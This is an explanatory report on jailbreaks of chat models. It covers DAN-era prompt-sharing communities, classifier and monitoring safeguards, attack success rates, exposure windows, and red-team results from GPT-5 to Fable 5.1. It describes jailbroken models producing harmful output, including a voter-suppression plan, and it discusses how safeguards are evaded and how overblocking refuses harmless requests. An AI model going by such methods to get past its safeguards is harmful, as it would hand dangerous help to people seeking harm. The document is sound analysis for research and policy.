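# Public jailbreaks of chat models: the harm they do and how developers and regulators respond

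## Safeguards, jailbreaks and what changes when a model is released

A chat model is a computer program that holds a written conversation in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are among the best known. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. The model adds one piece at a time until the answer is complete. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), a guide for policymakers from the US advocacy group ARI, simplifies this as picking each word from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000.

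The text used to train chat models includes chemistry, security research, hate speech and accounts of murders, so a model can produce material its developer does not want to provide. Safeguards are everything the developer does to prevent this, including training, filters, monitoring and account bans. People have looked for ways round them since chat models became public, and someone often posts a working method within days of a release. How much harm follows depends on who uses the method and what they could have done without it.

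### The layers around a model

The innermost layer of safeguards is training the model to decline certain requests, which the developer does after the model has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse instructions, tactics and planning that could enable violence, while still answering neutral questions about violence for historical or educational reasons. This training changes how the model responds but leaves its knowledge in place. Researchers have tried to remove the dangerous knowledge, but their methods miss some of it and make the model worse at other things, as ARI notes.

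Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check a chat model's requests and answers and block those they judge harmful. A classifier reads the request first and, if the request passes, can go on checking the answer as the model writes it. Running these checks costs money. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper design from Anthropic, in which a light first stage checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate second stage. The first stage can be oversensitive because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal. When a request is blocked, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, hands it to a less capable model and tells the user so, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

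Background monitoring can catch misuse that shows only across many messages, each harmless on its own. At OpenAI, automated tools flag a conversation or account, and trained staff then read it in context. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to catch new jailbreaks. It relaxed this rule for eligible customers in September 2026, with the release announced in *Made with Fable 5.1*.

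Developers can also act against a user's account. OpenAI's usage policies cover attempts to circumvent its safeguards. When the company bans someone, it disables the account, may ban the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI more often issues a warning or blocks a reply, and it describes bans as a measure for egregious behaviour in very limited circumstances. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a middle course, in which a model refuses a broader range of risky requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk. Account measures matter because finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, which the developer can see.

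Security people call stacking safeguards in this way "defence in depth". ARI calculates that if each of five layers stops 90% of attacks, and the layers fail independently, only 0.001% of attacks get through all five. That figure depends almost entirely on the layers being independent. But someone who writes a jailbreak tries it against the whole stack and keeps the version that passes, so the layers tend to fail together. Bans also usually come after the model has given its answer.

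### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few prohibited requests, while a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of them. Breadth matters because a harmful project usually needs answers to several different questions, and a narrow jailbreak will get only some of them.

Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ in how widely it has to work. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts a jailbreak as universal if the same added text works across many different requests, potentially in unrelated fields. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 defines it as a method that lets the user deal with the model as if its safeguards were not there. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the definition used.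 Cunningham and colleagues subjected their system to more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, which means testing safeguards by trying to defeat them with the developer's or a government's backing. No tester got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. But under the paper's own definition, a universal jailbreak has to work on only a majority of the questions in a field. A method that worked on six of the eight would not contradict the reported result, yet it would still be of considerable use. The testers did find narrower jailbreaks, as CNAS points out.

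Jailbreaks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of prohibited requests that a model answers when someone uses a jailbreak. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the attack success rates are 8.5% and 41%. But an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. A model that has refused a request nine times will probably refuse it again, though a skilled attacker also learns from each refusal.

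Published tests that allow repeated attempts show similar results. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half of the time when they had ten attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) charts the success rate within ten attempts for prompt injection, a related attack in which someone plants hostile instructions in material the model reads. That rate has been falling but remains fairly high.

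Some models produce harmful output without a jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found that some systems answered certain malicious requests directly. Anyone can get these answers by asking, so there is no bypass to publish. The developer has either left a gap in the safeguards or decided to allow the request.

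Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". A trick that gets a model to answer only these requests defeats a safeguard but yields little that could hurt anyone. Whether people call that a jailbreak depends partly on their interests. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

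### What release changes

Before a release, a limited number of people test the safeguards. Anthropic's outside bug bounty for Fable 5, which paid people to look for flaws, totalled just over 1,000 hours. If a million users each spent one minute trying to break a new model after its release, that would add up to nearly 16,700 hours. Most of them would find nothing, but a single user who succeeded could make the jailbreak public with one post.

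Once a jailbreak is posted, skill matters much less, because people who could never have found the method can paste it. Timings from the UK AI Security Institute hint at how much time this saves. Its expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public flaw against one system. Against another system, released six months later, the work took more than 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute presents the gap as progress in safeguards, which is partly right. Looking up a method is plainly faster than inventing one, but because the two systems differed, the timings can't show how much of the saving came from the flaw being public.

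How a model is released also determines whether the developer can fix its safeguards later. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can change the safeguards for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the files. Basic techniques cheaply remove its trained refusals, and whoever runs it can switch off any classifier around it. Hosting sites can take copies down, which keeps out casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall copies already downloaded. A published jailbreak of such a model adds little, since a determined user can remove the safeguards anyway.

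A UK AI Security Institute report covering models up to October 2025 cites outside data that put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Within a year, open models without safeguards will therefore provide much of what a jailbreak can now extract from a closed model, so the jailbreak's advantage to its user is often earlier access.

### Three clocks and the exposure window

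News stories tend to report that a model "fell" within hours or days, and so run together three different times.

Jailbreaks can be timed in three ways. The first is the time from release to the first bypass, which can be very short. CNAS reports that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing. Outsiders rarely know the true figure, because someone who finds a bypass may not report it. The second is the time until someone publishes a bypass. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay, so the public may never see a working method. The third is the time to a fix. In the Fable 5 case, the US government knew of a report describing a bypass by June 12, 2026, and on June 30 Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

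The exposure window is the time between the publication of a jailbreak and the fix that stops it. It doesn't include the time spent finding the jailbreak. If a bypass takes a month to find and then sits on a forum for another month, only the second month counts, though that is still a long window. A bypass that someone reports privately may have no exposure window.

In a hypothetical case, a company releases a closed model to a billion users. Someone posts a jailbreak on day 2, and the company blocks it on day 9, a window of seven days. If one user in a million tries the jailbreak in that window, that is 1,000 people.

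Most of the 1,000 people are curious or want a screenshot. Suppose one in 100, or ten people, intend harm. If each of them asks one question and the attack success rate is 50%, five get an answer. The danger this adds depends on uplift, which is what a model adds to a person's ability to do harm, beyond the tools and information already available. If a search engine would have told all five the same thing, the publication has embarrassed the company but put nobody in additional danger. If they could have learned it nowhere else, five people are more dangerous than they were before.

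The result depends heavily on guesses that nobody can check. If one in ten of the 1,000 people intends harm, 50 of them get an answer. If one in 10,000 does, the expected number is 0.05, or one person for every twenty such releases. The share is surely higher among people who look for a jailbreak than among users in general. Shortening the time a jailbreak works helps, but perhaps less than proportionally, because interest in a new method is likely to peak early and a fix doesn't remove answers people have already saved.

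The harm from a jailbreak also depends on what it helps people do, and helping one person get a weapon is worse than helping five people generate insults. Researchers can sometimes measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people could do without it. In a study by the UK institute, non-experts who used leading models to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with people who had only the internet (the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9). A feasible plan is still some way from a working experiment. Anthropic's draft severity scale also starts from uplift, and gives its lowest score to jailbreaks that offer no gain over existing tools.

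### Why no model is fully resistant, and what stricter blocking costs

Developers do not expect to eliminate jailbreaks. Anthropic calls it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant, and Cunningham and colleagues concede, in a paper on how well their own defence works, that no defence is perfect. The reason is how these systems learn. ARI uses the example of a program that tells cats from dogs by the shape of their ears and pupils. Training draws a boundary between the two groups, but that boundary is estimated from examples, so an unusual enough animal is misclassified. Refusal relies on the same kind of boundary, in a space with vastly more dimensions, and attackers search for wording that gets a prohibited request classified as acceptable.

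Developers can train a model to resist more attacks, but they need examples of a successful attack before they can train against it. Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in such attacks who works at Anthropic, has said that the field wrote "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". That seems fair if the aim is perfect resistance. Anthropic's more modest stated goal for Fable 5 is to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that the company can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

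The obvious way to make jailbreaking harder is to block more exchanges, but this also affects ordinary users. A classifier in effect scores each exchange and blocks everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Because harmful requests are rare, false positives can far outnumber them. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches all ten while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. It blocks about 1,000 harmless requests to catch ten harmful ones.

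A better classifier reduces the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Anthropic's first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points; a year later, Cunningham and colleagues had a system that flagged 0.05%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Interventions can also fall for reasons other than a better classifier. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and an update two months later cut the biology requests it passed to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). With Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's coding tool intervened around 60% less often per session, partly because Anthropic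 now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities.

A fix made under pressure tends to flag more harmless requests. The classifier that Anthropic trained against the June bypass flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than the one before it. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026), about a different set of Fable 5 safeguards, that users might see more false positives while Anthropic adapted its classifiers to new threats. Any estimate of a public jailbreak's effects should include these false positives. If the fix in the invented example wrongly blocks one more request in 100,000, and the billion users each send one request a day, the company turns away 10,000 more harmless requests a day because of a method that ten people meant to misuse.

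## The first ChatGPT jailbreaks and how they spread, 2022–2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and users began sharing jailbreaks on Reddit and the chat service Discord the same day. The best known is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a text that people pasted into the chat before their real question. Reddit users created it in December 2022, according to a CNBC report cited by the technology news site Neowin. The oldest copy that Shen, Chen and colleagues found for their paper *Do Anything Now* (2023) dates from January 8, 2023. OpenAI kept blocking versions of DAN, and users kept writing new ones. Someone posted DAN 5.0 on February 4, and two newer versions had appeared by February 7.

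### The press and OpenAI react

The outputs that alarmed reporters in February 2023 were mostly offensive text. Vice listed slurs, conspiracy theories, a call for a dictator to replace democracy and a statement endorsing violence and discrimination. Kotaku Australia (2023) compared the episode to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had pushed into posting racist messages in 2016, and noted that ChatGPT sometimes broke its rules when users simply told it to. Almost none of this text gave anyone a new ability, since a person who wants a list of slurs can easily find one. A December method that produced advice on building explosives was potentially more serious, but Vice doesn't report whether the advice was any good.

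People wrote jailbreak prompts for various reasons. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he wanted to expose ChatGPT's political biases and help programmers fix its failures. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could submit prompts and vote on them. He compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*). Albert also used jailbreaks to get imitations of Hemingway, which ChatGPT would write without one, because he preferred the jailbroken prose. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, used a jailbreak to get a basketball prediction that ChatGPT had refused to make, though the prediction turned out to be wrong.

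OpenAI declined to comment to Vice, though it seemed to have added filters by February 7. Vice's reporter could still get ChatGPT to respond as DAN, but it refused the worst requests. On February 16 the company published guidelines on how ChatGPT should handle sensitive subjects, which Kopytoff (2023) summarises as avoiding controversy or sticking to facts. By April, OpenAI was telling Metz that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but that it would warn or suspend users who kept breaking its policies, and might ban them. Greg Brockman, its president, wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason OpenAI released its models, and that the company was considering paying people who reported flaws.

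So OpenAI was treating public jailbreaks partly as free testing. That was reasonable while the typical result was an embarrassing screenshot, but Brockman himself expected the stakes to rise a lot.

### Who shared the prompts

To measure how widely jailbreaks were shared, Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 across 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these prompts as jailbreaks, mainly from the labels users had given them.

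Of the 803 accounts that had posted a jailbreak, 632 had posted only one. Most contributors were evidently amateurs. But 28 accounts refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active, on Discord, shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

The paper also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are groups of similarly worded prompts identified by software, not groups of people. More than 90% of these groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger ones lasted 208 days and reached seven sources on average. Shen and colleagues suggest that the large groups spread because their prompts worked better. Their tests support this only weakly. Prompts from the large groups succeeded 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5,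 against 64.4% for a sample from the small ones. Luck and early attention may have mattered about as much.

New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. The DAN family of jailbreaks took about a month to spread from its first Reddit forum to other forums and Discord. From September 2023, however, websites contributed more than 75% of the jailbreaks. Many came from FlowGPT, a site where people upload prompts for others to use. Some users there packaged a jailbreak with a model, so visitors no longer had to copy the prompt.

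Some Discord users slowed the spread by asking others to keep prompts off public platforms, where developers might notice them. One family of prompts that started on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Any measure of harm that starts counting at publication misses earlier use. A jailbreak that circulates in a closed group has fewer users than one on a public site, but the developer may take much longer to find and fix it.

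### What the jailbreaks unlocked

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They combined every question with five prompts from each of the 11 big families and submitted each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. They tested six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and three open-weight models, ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. An AI system judged whether each reply answered the question, but not whether the answer was correct. Its judgments matched human labels about 90% of the time.

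Across the six models, political lobbying had the highest attack success rate, at 85.5%, followed by legal opinion at 79.4% and pornography at 76.1%. That sounds like a list of the places where jailbreaks did the most damage. It isn't, because the models answered most of these questions without a jailbreak too. The rates for GPT-3.5 show the difference:

| Kind of request | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with a jailbreak (average) |
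|---|---|---|
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Pornography | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| Hate speech | 13.3% | 58.7% |
| Physical harm | 11.3% | 60.3% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% |

Jailbreaks made political lobbying requests less likely to succeed, because some were so clumsily designed that they provoked refusals. The requests in the most exposed categories were also fairly tame, such as one for advice on structuring a will to reduce inheritance tax and another for a series of campaign emails. OpenAI's written policy prohibited such requests, but its training had done little to stop the model from answering them, so a jailbreak added almost nothing.

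For fraud and malware, by contrast, the safeguards worked until someone used a jailbreak, and then they failed more often than not. With the most effective prompt, GPT-3.5 answered practically everything. The public prompts therefore removed a real barrier, but it is much less clear that they made anyone more dangerous, since Shen and colleagues did not compare the answers with what a search engine would have found. GPT-3.5 was also a weak model by today's standards, and its advice on fraud was probably generic.

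Many of the people sharing prompts wanted explicit stories instead. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,674 entries labelled as jailbreaks in the public files from Shen and colleagues' project, which contain more than Shen and colleagues' paper counted. They set aside 1,036, all from FlowGPT, as long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content. Only about a third of the entries were universal jailbreaks.

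### What the November 2023 update fixed

Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of five of the six models, but only LMSYS, which made Vicuna, had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper.

Jailbreak prompts became much less effective against GPT-3.5 with the version dated November 6, 2023. The 55 prompts from the big families had an average success rate of 68.5% on the March version and 67.1% on the June version, but 10.3% on the November version. On that version, 39 of the 55 (about 71%) succeeded less than 10% of the time. The most effective of the 55 still worked almost half of the time, and three prompts from smaller families stayed above 80%.

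After the November update, the model still answered prohibited questions about 41% of the time when no jailbreak was used, as often as before. But when a message contained one of the blocked jailbreak prompts, the model refused even to add one and one. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had introduced an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreaks themselves. Slightly reworded prompts worked much more often, so blocking the known wordings had not removed the underlying weakness.

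About ten months passed between the first DAN prompt in the data and this update. DAN probably didn't work on ChatGPT for that whole time, because OpenAI had been blocking individual versions of the prompt since at least February, and the researchers tested fixed versions of the model through OpenAI's developer service, where ChatGPT's own filters may not have applied. Still, 240 days is a very long time by later standards for a prompt that nearly always worked.

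In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analyzed more than two million real conversations with chatbots. In the part of the data that they could follow over time, toxic answers became less common in June 2023, whereas Shen and colleagues saw hardly any change that month. Both findings can be right, because Creo and colleagues count any exchange as a successful jailbreak if the user and the model are both toxic. Their data therefore include many crude conversations in which nobody used a special prompt, and the June update may have reduced toxic answers in those conversations without affecting DAN.

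They also found that users' attempts did not become more complex over time, and take this as evidence against an arms race. Shen and colleagues looked only at shared prompts and found that these grew longer, with peaks in the months when OpenAI released updates. Most likely, a few enthusiasts were adapting while most users carried on as before.

### How popular prompts replace one another

Piet and colleagues studied this turnover using 188 archived copies of Jailbreak Chat from February to December 2023. They had no record of what people pasted into ChatGPT, so they simulated it from the votes on 76 prompts. Half of the simulated users picked prompts that were already popular, and the other half picked those gaining votes fastest. In the simulation, a few prompts dominate for a while, and then others replace them. Some of this neat turnover comes from the method, which treats each prompt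 as arriving on the day its votes peaked. But the general pattern is plausible and fits the rapid succession of DAN versions.

New jailbreaks keep replacing old ones, which is a problem for classifiers. A classifier that Piet and colleagues trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week kept the overall miss rate at about 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless requests wrongly flagged. This required no new human labels. The classifier could be retrained on its own labels because each new generation of prompts closely resembled the last.

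That shortcut works poorly on new types of jailbreak. The researchers tested two machine-generated types that were absent from the training data, and the retrained classifier caught 10% and 14% of the successful ones. Another method, which takes more computation, checks whether a suspected jailbreak also gets the model to answer other harmful questions. It caught 51% and 79%. Developers therefore can't rely on a fixed list of known prompts or a classifier trained once, but they could collect new examples from public forums for free.

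### What became of the sharing communities

Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, according to Shen and colleagues, although its archived votes run until December. Reddit's main forum for jailbreaks, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, grew from about 13,500 members in 2023 to more than 229,000 by December 18, 2025, when Reddit banned it, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025). In its notice, Reddit cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site.

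By then, jailbreak users were also harming identifiable people. The Star (2025), summarising an investigation by WIRED, describes a user who posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to edit it to show her in a bikini, and another who supplied a fake image. Reddit removed the request and the fake image after WIRED contacted it, and confirmed that it had banned the forum. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026) gives "policy violations" as the reason for the ban, so it is unclear how much this exchange contributed.

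PiunikaWeb found that many of the forum's users moved to Discord, and others took their prompts to decentralised platforms. X changed its terms to prohibit jailbreaking from January 15, 2026. These bans make it harder for beginners to come across a working prompt. They also push sharing into places that developers can't easily watch, where a jailbreak can stay hidden for a long time, as the Discord prompts of 2023 did.

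Some of this activity has become commercial. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a paid tool that uses jailbroken Claude models to attack computer systems. Two months later, the security firm Sophos found a service called Luciferus for sale by subscription on a hacking forum. Its selling point is that the buyer needs no jailbreak, according to *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026). People who pay for such a service are presumably more serious about causing harm than most people who pasted the DAN prompt into ChatGPT.

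Pasted prompts have also become much less effective. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, altered each in 71 ways and tried the results on nine commercial models. About 2% of the attempts produced harmful content. The comparison with 68.5% in 2023 is rough, since many of the alterations probably spoiled prompts that would otherwise have worked, and all nine models are now old, but success rates have almost certainly fallen. In 2023 the best of three add-on filters that Shen and colleagues tested cut the average success rate by only nine percentage points. The leading developers now run far stronger classifiers around their models, though expert testers can still get past them, sometimes within hours.

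An example from October 2026 shows how both the effort jailbreaks take and what they produce have grown. In *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that it took a prolonged conversation to jailbreak Claude Opus 4.6, a model older than Fable 5. The model gave him an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting, with target cities, staffing needs and 135 fake TikTok personas. GPT-3.5 had answered nearly every lobbying question on request, but typically with a campaign email.

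## How long safeguards hold: from GPT-5 to the UK government's tests

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after its staff and outside testers had spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming it. At least three groups of researchers reported a jailbreak within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Four months later the UK government announced that the time needed to break a leading model had risen about 40-fold. These claims are compatible because they measure different things.

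### GPT-5's first day

Two security companies, NeuralTrust and Tenable, got GPT-5 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. NeuralTrust needed three messages and Tenable four, and both used variants of known techniques. Their tests showed that OpenAI's new safety training could fail within a short conversation, on a request the model should clearly have declined.

The two companies didn't show much more than that. People have made petrol bombs since the 1930s, and SC Media mentions no comparison between the model's instructions and what a search engine would have found. Getting one recipe from a conversation also doesn't show that the jailbreak works on other requests. Neither company reported getting help with biological weapons, which developers guard most heavily.

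The third group, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios. The bare model, which is roughly what a company gets if it builds a product on GPT-5 without writing safety instructions, scored only 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety. When SPLX added basic instructions, the scores rose to 43.4% and 57.1%. SPLX chose the scenarios and the scoring, so the absolute figures are hard to interpret. The size of the increase is more informative because it suggests that much of the protection depended on text that a customer might forget to write.

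OpenAI told SC Media that it was continually improving its safeguards. Its own results had given little reason to expect that GPT-5 would be impossible to jailbreak, since it resisted jailbreaks about as well as two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, on a standard academic test. Anthropic responded more combatively to a similar claim against Fable 5 in 2026, saying that the outputs offered no meaningful uplift, SecurityWeek reported.

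Publishing the GPT-5 jailbreaks probably did very little harm. They appeared almost immediately after the model's release, but a reader who copied the method got a recipe that was already easy to find. The techniques might also have worked on more dangerous requests, which would matter more, but the reports contain no evidence that they did.

### The 40-fold rise

The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks produced prohibited answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The 40-fold difference in expert time comes from two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, one of which took 10 minutes and the other more than 7 hours. The two resulting jailbreaks performed about equally well.

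The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as an increase "from minutes to several hours between model generations". That is a generous reading, because the institute doesn't name the two systems or say that the same developer made both. The comparison would look the same if one developer took safeguards more seriously than the other. The ratio would also have been smaller if the first developer had fixed the public flaw that made the 10-minute result possible.

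The improvement is still credible because several companies had added real-time monitoring and put more work into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. But two tests are too few to establish a rate of progress, so they are no basis for expecting another 40-fold rise every six months.

The institute can also get help that a criminal would not. When it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it access to unreleased prototypes and to versions of the model with some guardrails removed, as well as internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately. If the seven-hour test ran under similar conditions, an equally skilled outsider would probably have needed longer and might have lost several accounts. The institute expects a novice would need far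 longer.

Seven hours is still not much for a serious group. At a few hundred dollars an hour, a specialist would cost perhaps $2,000. Finding a specialist willing to do the work is harder than paying for one. The institute cautions that the comparison counts how often a model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

### Results from 2026

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported the test of Anthropic's new classifiers in which testers found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. One method, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to six or seven of the eight questions, enough to be universal under the paper's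 looser definition.

The new system looks stronger than its predecessor. Testers had found 13 methods of that severity in 695,000 attempts on the older classifiers, and four of them got answers to all eight questions. At the same rate, 198,000 attempts on the new system would have produced three or four. If attempts were independent, testers would find one or none about one time in nine even if the new system were no stronger, so the evidence for an improvement is encouraging but fairly thin.

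The results depended on who did the testing, too. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme also failed to find a method that got a cheaper intermediate version to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

CNAS treats January as a high point for defenders, after which attackers began to regain the advantage. In February the UK institute published a stronger method for finding jailbreaks, which CNAS says began a new era in which they are easier to find. CNAS's main evidence is the institute's results on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. But the January test concerned weapons of mass destruction, while the institute's GPT-5.5 test concerned cyberattacks and used different testers. Comparing them therefore can't establish that jailbreaking became easier in the spring, though it may well have.

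Even so, the institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks that took the model many steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check whether the final set worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI does report that the final set blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found and verified. That protection is useful, but safeguards that block every known jailbreak can still fail against new ones.

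Fable 5 followed in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concludes that breaking its cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". As CNAS notes, it also reports that the UK institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and had extended it to multi-step tasks within days. Both statements can be fair, since very few people have the institute's skills. The classifiers worked very well against someone who doesn't try to evade them. In one test of whether the model could attack browser software, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, although on average only after 27 steps.

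For GPT-5.6, released in July, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on standard data-centre chips. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking test under the early safeguards, and none after OpenAI improved them. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. So the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, and the protection came from the blocking.

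The UK institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. OpenAI worked to block these jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI also set the safeguards on Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, to block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before. It admits this can get in the way of harmless users.

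The reported results for the September releases are better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, meaning one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, and broad, on a model that offers high uplift. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it got a working attack with help from a weaker model, which Anthropic says was responsible for the critical steps. Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful answers to two.

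These are good results, but Anthropic's account of the outside testing names only three private firms. It doesn't mention the UK institute, whose testers had broken Fable 5 within hours. It therefore lacks the most informative comparison, which would be the same experts attacking both models. GPT-6 Astra, also released in September, has a similar gap. OpenAI checked it against jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new automated attacks, but the safety overview gives no figure for how long an expert needs to jailbreak it.

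### Broken in a day and 40 times harder

The main results differ in subject, in what counted as success and in how the testers measured effort:

| Test | Subject | What counted as success | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 (NeuralTrust and Tenable) | Petrol bombs | One set of instructions | Three or four messages, within a day of release |
| Two unnamed systems, reported December 2025 (UK AI Security Institute) | Biological misuse | A universal jailbreak with a high rate of compliance | 10 minutes for one, over 7 hours for the other |
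| Anthropic's classifiers, January 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | All eight questions, in at least half the usual detail | No success in 1,736 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 (UK AI Security Institute) | Cyberattacks | Prohibited answers to all of OpenAI's test requests | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 (UK AI Security Institute) | Cyberattacks | A universal jailbreak | Often within hours |
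| Fable 5.1, September 2026 (Trajectory Labs) | Cyberattacks | A working attack from the model alone | No success in about 74 hours |

"Broken in a day" refers to calendar time since release, while the institute counts hours of expert work. An expert who needs seven hours to break a model can start and finish on launch day, so even a 40-fold improvement is compatible with a jailbreak that day.

Headlines about jailbreaks also depend on how many people attempt them. Suppose 100 teams attack a new model on its first day, and each has a 3% chance of finding a bypass. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. If the developer makes the next model ten times harder to break, so that each team's chance falls to 0.3%, the chance of at least one success drops to 26%. But if that model attracts 1,000 teams, the chance returns to 95%. The press would report that both models were broken on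 day one and miss the improvement. Successes are also more likely to be publicized, because they give security companies free advertising, while teams seldom announce failures.

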